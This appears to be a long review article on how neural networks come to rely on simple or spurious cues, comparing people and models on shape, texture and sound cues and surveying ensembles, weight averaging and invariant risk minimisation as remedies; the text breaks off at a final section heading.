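A network can learn other cues when a simple one is less reliable. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained a network on small images containing both a pattern of scattered dots and a combination of symbols. Either cue alone was enough to identify which of three classes an image belonged to. The network scored 96% on images with only the pattern and 33%, or chance, on images with only the symbols. When the pattern was wrong in 23% of the training images, the network learned both cues, scoring 77% on the pattern and 85% on the symbols.

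The network took about 850 passes through the data to learn the symbols alone, compared with 95 for the pattern. When both cues were present and perfect, training ended after about 46 passes, long before the symbols could have had much effect. Errors in the pattern kept training going. An error rate of 5% was not enough to do this in Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, but the cues were too different for the two results to establish a threshold.

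### Cues that are learned but not used

All of these tests measure the network's output, but a network might represent a cue internally without using it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, checked this by training simple linear classifiers (probes) to read colour, shape or texture from a network's internal activity. In a network trained on images where colour and shape both predicted the label, the probe could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than in an untrained network. The better-represented cue was always the one that was easier to read before training, but training rarely erased the other cue completely.

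*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes work in which retraining only a network's last layer, on data from the new conditions, was enough to make the network use the core features. The earlier layers had learned those features, but the last layer had given them too little weight. This weakens the claim that networks fail to learn complex cues, though retraining helps with robustness only after someone has collected data from the new conditions.

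In the most extreme cases, little of the unused cue may be recoverable from the network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with digits and vehicles on a small network, which still relied entirely on the digits. Switching to Muon, a recent optimiser designed to learn from weaker signals, did not help. Probes trained on the middle layers of five early networks told cars from trucks 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that this figure is probably too high, because the probe was almost as powerful as the original network.

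Yunis then trained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the strongest directions in the weights from earlier rounds. Networks from later rounds did use the vehicles, and swapping cars and trucks made them wrong more than 70% of the time. By then the blocking had removed much of the signal from the digits, and the error on ordinary new images had risen. So the later networks mostly replaced one cue with another. On larger image networks, the method was no better than ordinary training from several random starts.

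### More data, pretraining and dropout

More training data can change which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per label for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost for N examples is L + ND. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

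N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the learner switches to it at 20,000 examples. If the simple cue is perfect, the complex rule saves nothing, and the learner never switches, however much data it has. The theory therefore predicts that more data would not have helped with the 249 perfect but complex cues.

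Marty and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of coloured digits and found the number at which they switched from using colour to using shape. Across these tests and others with a different set of cues, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual, though, and networks near the switching point relied partly on each cue.

Larger datasets did not always make the networks more robust. When the images also contained complex watermarks that revealed each image's environment, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. The theory compares rules that each use a separate set of features, so it does not yet cover a model that combines many partly predictive cues.

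Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining should help because a pretrained network already contains part of the complex rule, which makes the rest easier to learn. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers some support. When a model learned an easy and a hard feature together, the easy one dominated its internal representation. When it learned the hard one first, this dominance disappeared in some analyses.

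Making the network bigger seems to have less effect. Wolnitza and Dellen saw the same pattern with up to ten hidden layers. Shah and colleagues' test with 249 complex cues used a layer of 2,000 units.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does create redundancy, but among hidden units rather than input cues. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained small networks on logic problems and found that dropout spread the same information across more hidden units, so the networks could lose more of those units without failing. If the units all respond to colour, however, this redundancy doesn't help when colour becomes misleading.

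Dropping the cues themselves would be more useful. In the two-cue linear model, removing each cue at random half the time makes both contribute equally after enough training, because the model has to predict the label from whichever one remains. Removing a cue is simple when each one is a separate input, but harder in an image, where the same pixels carry colour, shape and size.

### Early cue precision

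The June 2026 study by Park and colleagues tests whether a network's reliance on a cue depends on how well the cue predicted the label early in training. They call this the cue's *precision*, meaning how often it matches the label, not how noisy it is. The table gives fuller results for their ten-class classifiers of textured photographs. Most of the fixed image representations these classifiers used came from pretrained networks. The second column shows how much information the texture carries about the class, calculated from the match rate.

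| Texture matches class in training | Information in texture | Correct when texture conflicts | Answer follows conflicting texture | Correct with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 57% | 5% | 66% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55% | 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 51% | 18% | 66% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 45% | 29% | 63% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11% | 86% | 36% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs as the share of training images with the correct texture rises from 75% to 100%. When the texture is wrong in a quarter of the images, the classifier still learns to recognise the objects almost as well as it would without a useful texture. Accuracy with the texture removed falls to 36% when the texture is never wrong in training. The same representations can support 66%, so the classifier is not using all the object information available to it. This fits the result with dots and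 symbols, where a pattern that was wrong in 23% of images left enough error for the network to learn the second cue.

Classifiers can have the same ordinary test accuracy even when they rely on different cues. For one vision transformer, Park and colleagues compared a classifier trained on images whose texture matched the object half the time with one trained on degraded images whose texture always matched. Both scored about 89% on images in which the texture matched as often as in training. When the texture conflicted with the object, the first scored 73% and the second 4%.

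Networks trained from scratch did much worse when cues conflicted. With a 75% match rate, they were right in only 9% of conflicts and followed the texture in 75% of them. Pretraining probably explains part of the gap, because it makes object information easy for the final classifier to use. In a related test with handwritten digits, the classifiers that did best on conflicts used representations from which a probe could easily decode the digit's shape.

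Park and colleagues then trained the from-scratch networks further on images in which texture was a very reliable guide. Networks first trained on images where texture was no better a guide than chance had been right in 31% of conflicts. After one pass through the new images they were right in 5%, and after 48 passes they followed the texture every time. Park and colleagues conclude that training has to keep the misleading cue unreliable throughout, because making it unreliable only early on does not give lasting protection.

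This need not contradict blocking, in which learning one cue first prevents an animal from learning another. Blocking requires the first cue to leave almost no error, and a network that is right in only 31% of conflicts still has a lot of error for the texture to remove. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognise, the effect of early training lasted longer. After one pass of further training, a small convolutional network was still right in 63% of conflicts if the texture had matched a quarter of the time at first, compared with 13% if it had matched three quarters of the time. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would therefore predict that protection lasts longest in networks that recognise the objects almost perfectly before training introduces the misleading cue.

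## People and networks tested on the same cues

Training experiments show which cues a network learns to use, but not whether people would do better with the same material. To find out, researchers give people and networks the same images or sounds, with some cues missing, added or in conflict.

### Texture against shape

The best-known comparison, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), first removed cues by reducing photographs of objects to black silhouettes or line drawings. People recognised these much better than convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

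To keep the images closer to photographs, the researchers combined conflicting cues in the same image. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. For example, they gave a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category, knowing that no answer counted as wrong. Four networks designed between 2012 and 2015 classified the same images.

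When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the networks, the figure ranged from 17% to 43%. The researchers told ten other people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but these people still had a substantial bias towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks recognise objects mainly by local texture and people by shape. They suggested that this explains human robustness, because noise, rain and snow disturb texture more than shape. If so, human robustness comes from relying on one better cue rather than from having many.

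Repainting the ImageNet training images in the styles of random paintings means that texture no longer indicates the class. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. It also handled most of the distortions in the same study better, but its results on the broader ImageNet-C test were mixed.

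| Training images | Score on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 77.3 |
| Both | 69.3 |

The network trained only on repainted images did better on noise but worse on changes in brightness and most kinds of blur. On average, replacing texture with shape did not help, but training on both kinds of image did. That could be because the network can use both cues, or because the combined training set was twice as large. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that repainting may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape bias.

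### Preference and dependence

A conflict test measures which cue wins when two disagree, not how much an observer depends on either. People recognised almost all of the 48 texture pictures on their own, so they can use texture even though they rarely follow it in a conflict. (Some of these pictures showed many copies of an object, such as rows of bottles, and so contained shapes too.)

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, an observer may follow one because it is conspicuous. They also find three faults in the original design. The texture pictures also contained colour and fragments of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image. People answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

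They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, this time with written category names on the buttons. The researchers cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

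| Cue reduced | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, not texture. But the comparison between rows is weaker than it looks, because they did not remove equal amounts of each cue. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have hurt performance more. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, and they show that a better training recipe closed much of the gap between ResNet-50 and people without changing the architecture.

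Removing cues also brings back the problem the conflict test was meant to avoid. A network may fail on shuffled images because of the unnatural edges between the pieces. Some modern training methods cut out or mix parts of images, so the networks that did well may have been better prepared for damaged images.

The most useful figure for judging redundancy is the 76% that people retained when shuffling disrupted most of the shape. They must have used some combination of texture, colour and whatever shape survived inside the pieces. The small losses in the other rows are harder to interpret. People might lose little without texture because other cues replace it, or because they hardly used it.

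Removing two cues at once could separate these explanations. Suppose an observer recognises an object from its shape with probability 0.9 and, independently, from its texture with probability 0.6, and needs only one of them. Accuracy with both cues is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%. Removing texture lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points and removing shape lowers it by 36, but removing both lowers it by 96. If the observer used only shape, removing texture as well as shape would not lower accuracy any further. Burgert and colleagues removed pairs of cues for networks. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and very low with only colour. They did not report the same test for people.

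They also found that dependence on each cue varies with the training data. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, so the architecture alone does not determine which cue a network prefers.

### What a ratio can hide

The usual score in a conflict test is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the first can barely use either cue. When they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, the shape score rose even though the networks became worse at using both cues.

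The conflict images are also hard for people to classify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to classify images from the original test and from a new set that shows shape and texture separately. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture for the original images, and 0.98 and 0.80 for the new ones. People may therefore have favored shape in the original test partly because they could not identify the textures.

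On the new images, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture. Its texture score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, those that used both cues well tended to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This supports using several cues in familiar conditions but does not test robustness. Redundancy also requires two cues for the same object. The new set measures shape with objects such as clocks and texture with objects such as strawberries, so a model could score well on both without having two cues for any single object.

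Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, come closer to that requirement because they derive both cues from the same photograph. One version smooths away texture but keeps the edges. The other divides the image into 32 irregular cells and fills each with a random piece of the same image, which destroys most of the shape. If Q_S, Q_T and Q_O are a model's accuracies on the shape version, the texture version and the original, their robustness score is

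R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2Q_O).

A model scores close to 1 only if either cue alone is nearly enough. The researchers compared this score with the accuracy that 43 image classifiers kept under noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions.

| Model | Shape version | Texture version | Shape choices in conflict test | Accuracy kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 | 92% | 99% | 54% | 80% |
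| ConvNeXt | 84% | 97% | 35% | 78% |
| CLIP | 80% | 76% | 56% | 70% |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 85% | 18% | 67% |
| VGG-19 | 23% | 77% | 12% | 51% |

CLIP classified images by shape most often when the cues conflicted, but it was less robust than ConvNeXt, which did better with either cue alone. Across all 43 models, the rank correlation with robustness was 0.95 for the new score and 0.79 for the conflict score.

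This is the strongest evidence so far that networks able to use either of two cues are more robust, but only to corruption. Its weakness is that smoothing and shuffling also damage an image, so a large, well-trained model may cope with all kinds of damage for the same reason, whether or not it combines cues.

The second cue also seems to contribute little. Accuracy on the shape version alone already correlated with robustness at 0.89. For models that label every pixel of a scene instead of naming one object, adding texture made the prediction of robustness worse. On two sets of scenes, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.85 for the shape version alone, but 0.47 and 0.48 for the combined score with the same 32 cells. In that task, a good shape cue appears to matter more than having two cues.

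### Sounds without the main location cues

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and louder than the right. These differences in time and level are the main cues to its horizontal direction. *Robust spatial hearing beyond primary interaural cues*, a 2025 preprint, compares people with neural networks trained to locate sounds, using natural and artificial sounds with and without these two cues. People located sounds best with both cues. With neither cue, they still did better than chance, while the networks failed. The networks were accurate only on sounds similar to those in their training.

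The researchers suggest that people draw on a wider range of features, while training leads networks to the simplest ones. The human result shows that people can use some other information when both main cues are missing. But performance that is better than chance may still be far from accurate, so the other cues may be poor substitutes. Training on sounds that always include both main cues also does little to teach a network to manage without them. Training networks on sounds that sometimes lack these cues would show whether networks can learn to use the remaining ones.

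Networks learn several location cues in suitable conditions. *Models optimized for real-world tasks* describes networks trained on natural sounds in simulated rooms, with simulated responses from both ears as input. Earlier networks of this kind had reproduced how people rely on time and level differences between the ears at different pitches, and how people judge height from the way each ear filters sound. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* reports a model that located natural sounds about as accurately as people did in quiet and in background noise, though slightly less accurately in the loudest noise. Such a model can match people in fairly natural conditions but still fail when an experimenter removes its main cues.

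*Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (2025) compares how well people and models locate the source of a sound when a picture agrees with it, conflicts with it or gives no help. People were more accurate and relied on hearing when the picture was misleading or absent. The models often followed the picture and sometimes did no better than chance. The causal-inference model predicts both this human result and the ventriloquist effect, though the two may seem at odds. According to the model, people should discount a picture when they judge that the sound probably came from somewhere else.

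### Adding shading and shadows

An added cue may help most where the existing cues are weak, or where they already work well. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, the source of the texture-swapped objects in the opening section, compares these possibilities. Its 120,000 images show computer-modelled objects from many angles, with or without shading and the shadows an object casts on itself.

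These cues raised networks' accuracy by more percentage points than people's, but they eliminated a larger share of people's errors, about 38% compared with 15% for networks. People benefited mainly when they saw objects from unusual angles, where an outline is often hard to interpret, while networks benefited most when the angles were familiar.

The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. If so, people can use shading in place of the outline, but networks cannot. However, limits on accuracy could produce a similar pattern. People may already recognise nearly every object from a familiar angle, so adding shading can improve their accuracy only slightly. Networks may do so badly at unusual angles that adding shading is not enough for them to recognise the object. A comparison at matched levels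 of difficulty would help rule this out.

### Likeness to human vision and resistance to attack

If human vision is robust because of the cues it uses, models that resemble it more closely might also be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* with 144 image models and 105 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure how well a model matches primate brain recordings, matches human behaviour, and performs on image tasks. The researchers then attacked each model with AutoAttack, a set of four methods that search for small changes to an image that cause errors. They let each pixel value change by at most one step out of 255.

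| Average score on | Variance in robustness explained, weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Match to brain recordings | 9% | 3% |
| Match to human behaviour | 6% | 0% |
| Image tasks | 19% | 2% |

Overall likeness to human vision is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to attack, and a worse one as the attack gets stronger. Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance better, including a match to brain responses to texture and a preference for shape in conflict tests. Hoak and colleagues see these as promising targets for more robust models. But they examined 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three attack strengths), and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance if there were no real relationships.

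Adversarial training could also explain the link with shape preference. Hoak and colleagues included some models trained to withstand attacks, and Kim and colleagues found that such training raises the shape score on the original conflict images. On Kim and colleagues' own images, which show the cues separately, the training did not significantly change the preference or make networks better at using either cue. Adversarial training could therefore raise both the shape score on conflict images and resistance to attack without making a model's use of cues more human-like.

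The selection of models also limits the result. The researchers left out all seven models with a first stage built to imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. These models were among the most relevant to the question.

### More cues, better cues or more experience

People might also be robust because they have seen so much. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this explanation on 146 children aged 4 to 15, along with adults and networks. They identified objects in pictures that were distorted or covered in black and white specks. Children aged 4 to 6 already did better than networks trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. Like adults, children relied heavily on shape when it conflicted with texture.

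Some networks match adults on distorted images, but most of those had trained on between 14 million and 3.6 billion images. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives and concluded that children need relatively little data. This is evidence against quantity alone as the explanation for human robustness, but weaker evidence against variety. A child sees the same cup from many angles, in different light and partly hidden, and can also pick it up, an experience that a million separate photographs don't provide.

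The test also favoured people somewhat, because the researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid discouraging the children. Burgert and colleagues' selection favoured networks, since they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Either choice can change the size of the gap between people and networks.

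The main evidence that better cues help is that people prefer shape from an early age, and reliance on shape predicts robustness to corruption in many networks. People can also still do some tasks when a main cue is missing, as with shuffled photographs or sounds that don't differ between the ears, which suggests that having more cues helps. Both explanations could be true, and varied experience may be why people learn both a good shape cue and several substitutes for it.

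Researchers can use networks to separate these explanations because they can control all of the training data. They could train one group of networks on images in which only shape is always reliable, and another on images in which every cue is sometimes missing. If both groups trained on the same number of objects and an equal variety of views, a difference between them on new kinds of shift would be hard to attribute to the amount or variety of training data alone.

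## Making models rely on different cues

A network that could use several cues often relies on just the easiest one. If several networks rely on different cues, averaging them might restore the redundancy that each one lacks. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) make the strongest theoretical case for this in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that using more spurious features can help a model perform better under distribution shift, as long as the features differ from one another.

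Their worked example has three classes, such as dog, cow and camel. Two models each use two invariant cues, which always indicate the right class, and three spurious cues. The models share no cues. Each cue gives one point to the class it indicates, and the class with the most points wins. In training, every cue is right. After the shift, each spurious cue independently breaks with probability p and then indicates one of the three classes at random. At p = 0.9, a spurious cue indicates the right class 40% of the time and each wrong class 30% of the time.

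A single model is wrong if all three spurious cues indicate the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two of them indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, which has probability 6(p/3)³, the right class ties for first place and the model guesses correctly half the time. The model's accuracy is 1 − 5p³/27, or 86.5% at p = 0.9. The paper's main text gives 1 − p³/9, or 92%, which counts only the errors from ties, but the proof and the simulation in its appendix both give 86.5%.

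Averaging the two models' scores combines four invariant cues with six spurious ones. A wrong class can now outscore the correct one only if at least five of the six spurious cues indicate it, though four can be enough for a tie. The accuracy is 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729, or 97.3%.

The improvement comes entirely from the models using different spurious cues. If both models used the same two invariant cues, each cue would count twice and the result would not change. If they used the same three spurious cues, the average would be right exactly as often as either model alone.

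Averaging two models' scores can even give the right answer when both models are wrong. Lin and colleagues imagine a brown dog on grass, shown to two models trained on pictures where cows stood on grass and camels were brown. One model uses shape and background, and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other uses shape and fur, and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is "dog". This requires at least three classes, because with only two, both wrong models would score the same wrong class highest, and so would their average.

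### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that spurious cues fail separately. The table shows the same scoring for two other patterns of failure. In all three rows, p is 0.9 and each spurious cue is right 40% of the time.

| How the spurious cues fail | One model | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Each cue separately | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Each model's three cues together, but the two models separately | 40% | 82% |
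| All six cues together | 40% | 40% |

The middle row has the largest gain, so averaging can help a lot even when each model's own cues fail together. But if one change makes all six cues indicate the same wrong class, adding a second model doesn't help.

The benefit of averaging also depends on having more invariant evidence to match the extra spurious cues. A single model with two invariant cues and six spurious ones would be right only 81% of the time, less often than with three spurious cues. Averaging helps because it divides the same total influence among more spurious cues, so each one matters less. Lin and colleagues find that averaging can do harm if one of the models has learned no invariant cues.

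### Thirty-two coloured patches

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In the test, each patch took a random colour with probability p. The networks averaged together differed only in their random starting weights. For comparison, they also gave all 32 patches in an image the same colour, which made the patches a single cue.

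| Patches | Networks averaged | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 71% | 49% | 26% |
| Different | 2 | 79% | 55% | 29% |
| Different | 16 | 87% | 65% | 34% |
| Identical | 1 | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| Identical | 16 | 37% | 28% | 19% |

Even one network did much better with different patches than with identical ones, so it must have used several of them. It may not have relied on just one because the patches were about equally easy to learn, unlike the colours and shapes in earlier experiments. With identical patches, averaging didn't help because every network had learned the same cue.

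The networks still used the patches very unevenly. At p = 0.7, counting one vote per patch would identify about 99% of the digits, compared with 87% for the average of sixteen networks. The networks also seem to have ignored the digits themselves. With identical patches, their accuracy was the same as the share of images in which the colour matched the digit, which was 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9. These shares include random colours, which match the digit one time in ten.

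### Averaging a model before and after fine-tuning

The best-known practical example uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can classify photographs without training on a particular set of labels. Fine-tuning CLIP, or training it further on a specific task, makes it more accurate on that task but often less accurate under distribution shift. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their outputs. If θ₀ is the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned weights, the new model's weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

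The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for a smaller version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The other five test sets contain newly collected photographs, artworks, sketches, objects in unusual positions, and photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| New photographs | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
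| Artworks | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Sketches | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| Unusual positions | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% |
| Misclassified photographs | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% |

On the last four sets, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, yet the average of the two did better than the original. The two models must therefore have had different strengths. Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model also did better than models taken from various points during fine-tuning, which suggests that its advantage did not come simply from being less heavily fine-tuned. Averaging helped with other shifts too. On a wildlife recognition test with a change of location, the averaged model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned model.

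Lin and colleagues found that the averaged model was right about a substantial number of pictures that both of the other models got wrong. This fits their theory, but nobody has labelled the cues CLIP uses as spurious or invariant. Their evidence that the models use different cues comes from heat maps of the image regions that affect each prediction. The models might have learned different invariant cues rather than different spurious ones, and averaging them would help in that case too.

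Averaging models' weights often works better under distribution shift than averaging their outputs. In Lin and colleagues' simplified model, this is because a cue that both models use gets four times the influence of an unshared cue when the weights are averaged, but only twice the influence when the outputs are. Weight averaging therefore does better if the shared cues are mostly invariant, which Lin and colleagues conjecture is true of real networks. Consistent with this, weight averaging did better on the variants of ImageNet but not on four unrelated tasks, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught few relevant invariant cues.

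### An overconfident member

Averaging works less well when one model's scores are much larger than the other's. If the model that misclassified the brown dog as a camel gave scores three times as large, the totals would be 1.6 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 1.8 for camel, so the pair would predict "camel". In the example with ten cues, accuracy falls from 97.3% to 93.5% if one model's scores are more than five times as large as the other's.

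Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on the misclassified photographs. It was right 37% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of more than 70%. Adjusting its confidence using ordinary ImageNet photographs did not correct its overconfidence on the shifted ones.

Lin and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by fine-tuning with label smoothing, which gives the correct class a target probability below 100%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. This raised the averaged model's mean accuracy on the five shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Part of the gain could come from the fine-tuned model being better, so they also tried giving less weight to the original fine-tuned model. That raised the mean to 64.1%, but they chose the weight separately for each shifted test set.

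### Several versions of one image

Yeo and colleagues make networks learn different cues by giving them different versions of the same image, rather than relying on different starting weights. One network gets the original image, and the others get versions showing edges, shades of grey, coarse patterns, sharpened detail and so on. Simple fixed operations produce these versions, so the method needs no extra labels.

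In the ImageNet test described in the opening section, most of the 8.4-point improvement over a single network came from ordinary averaging, and using different versions contributed about 2.6 points.

The full method has mostly been tested on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, such as estimating depth. It combines the networks' estimates by inverse-variance weighting, and the right weights depend on the corruption. For estimating surface orientation, the version with only coarse patterns helped most with noise, and the sharpened version helped most with changes in contrast.

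To make the networks' predicted uncertainties reliable, Yeo and colleagues trained the networks so that these uncertainties matched the actual error on images with added noise or blur, while the estimates stayed nearly unchanged. The uncertainties then tracked the error on eleven other kinds of distortion, and weighting the networks' estimates by uncertainty worked better than weighting them equally. Even without this training, the method did better than an ordinary ensemble.

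A single network that received all the versions at once did worse under distortion in all three tasks. It had the same redundant inputs, but nothing made it use more than one of them. Each separate network has to rely on its assigned version, although two versions may still contain the same misleading cue.

The method's main limit is that, as Park and colleagues point out, a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut. If a cow is standing on a beach, blurring the photograph or turning it grey hides some details, but the sand is still in every version.

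Yeo and colleagues also ran a small attack test. On depth prediction, the strongest attack gave an error of 9.8 for a single network, 10.5 for an ordinary ensemble and 6.8 for their method. A network trained against the same attack had an error of only 2.7. The test used one attack method with at most 20 steps, so it is weak evidence of how their method would perform against a determined attacker.

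### Training networks to differ

Another approach rewards networks during training for differing from one another. This is hard because networks can differ in ways unrelated to useful cues. Yeo and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier methods of this kind had not clearly outperformed ordinary ensembles, except against adversarial attacks.

One method in Yunis's 2026 thesis penalises networks for judging the same pairs of examples to be similar. On image tasks with a distribution shift, a simple classifier trained on these networks' features did substantially better than one trained on the features of an ordinary ensemble. But in language modelling, no version of the method beat an ordinary ensemble on text from a different source. Three other methods also failed to do so, including one that rewards ensemble members for making different predictions and one that gives more weight to words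 that earlier members got wrong.

Members of an ordinary ensemble may already disagree in useful ways. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports that networks trained on digits with a shortcut disagreed more on unfamiliar images than networks trained without one. Such disagreement could help users detect a shift even when the ensemble's average prediction is wrong. However, larger ensembles are more likely to include members that make the same predictions.

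Some researchers train many different models and then choose the best one for the new conditions. This can work even if most of the models rely on misleading cues, but it requires labelled examples from those conditions. Averaging the models' predictions doesn't require these examples, but models that rely on misleading cues still affect the result.

### Keeping only invariant features

A rival programme tries to remove spurious features instead of spreading reliance across them. Its best-known method is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. The training data come from several known environments. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w that uses it, such that the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment:

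minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R_e(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every environment e.

R_e is the average loss in environment e. In the toy problem with cows and camels, a classifier that uses only the background should give "cow" log-odds of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, for a grass background in an environment where the background matches the class in 95% of cases. The log-odds should be 3.5 where it matches in 97% and 4.6 where it matches in 99%. No single background-only classifier is best in all three environments, so the constraint rules out using the background alone. The animal always matches the class, so the same animal-based classifier is best in every environment.

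IRM can identify a cue as spurious only if the cue's relation to the class varies among the training environments. If the background had matched the class in 97% of cases in every environment, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

Lin and colleagues object that IRM needs many environments, has no general guarantee for nonlinear models and is hard to optimise in deep networks. They add that it has repeatedly failed to beat ordinary training on realistic datasets. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes growing evidence that gains from IRM and similar methods do not always persist under a real distribution shift.

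Suitable environments are hard to find because datasets that look different may share the same shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined models that answer questions about a text. Most models trained on other datasets relied on the shortcuts of SQuAD, a standard dataset, at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. IRM might therefore fail to reject the shared shortcuts if it used these datasets as environments. A model might also score well on a new dataset because the same shortcut works there, which would make that dataset a poor test of robustness.

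Supporters of invariance can reply, with good reason, that a model using only invariant features cannot be misled when spurious ones change. In Lin and colleagues' example, two invariant cues alone would always give the right answer, compared with 97.3% for the average. The results on coloured digits also support this, since even sixteen networks scored only 34% when most of the patches had random colours, although small networks can normally recognise handwritten digits well from their shape.

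The two sides also measure robustness differently. IRM is designed to guard against the worst possible shift, while Lin and colleagues calculate average accuracy over random shifts. An average of two models can be right under most random shifts but always wrong under a shift where all the spurious cues indicate the same wrong class.

Relying only on an invariant cue lowers accuracy in familiar conditions when that cue is unreliable. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small images with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Each shortcut was right 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% in familiar conditions, while accuracy based on the animals alone was only about 73%. However, the ordinary network was always wrong when all four shortcuts were misleading.

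### When removing one shortcut exposes another

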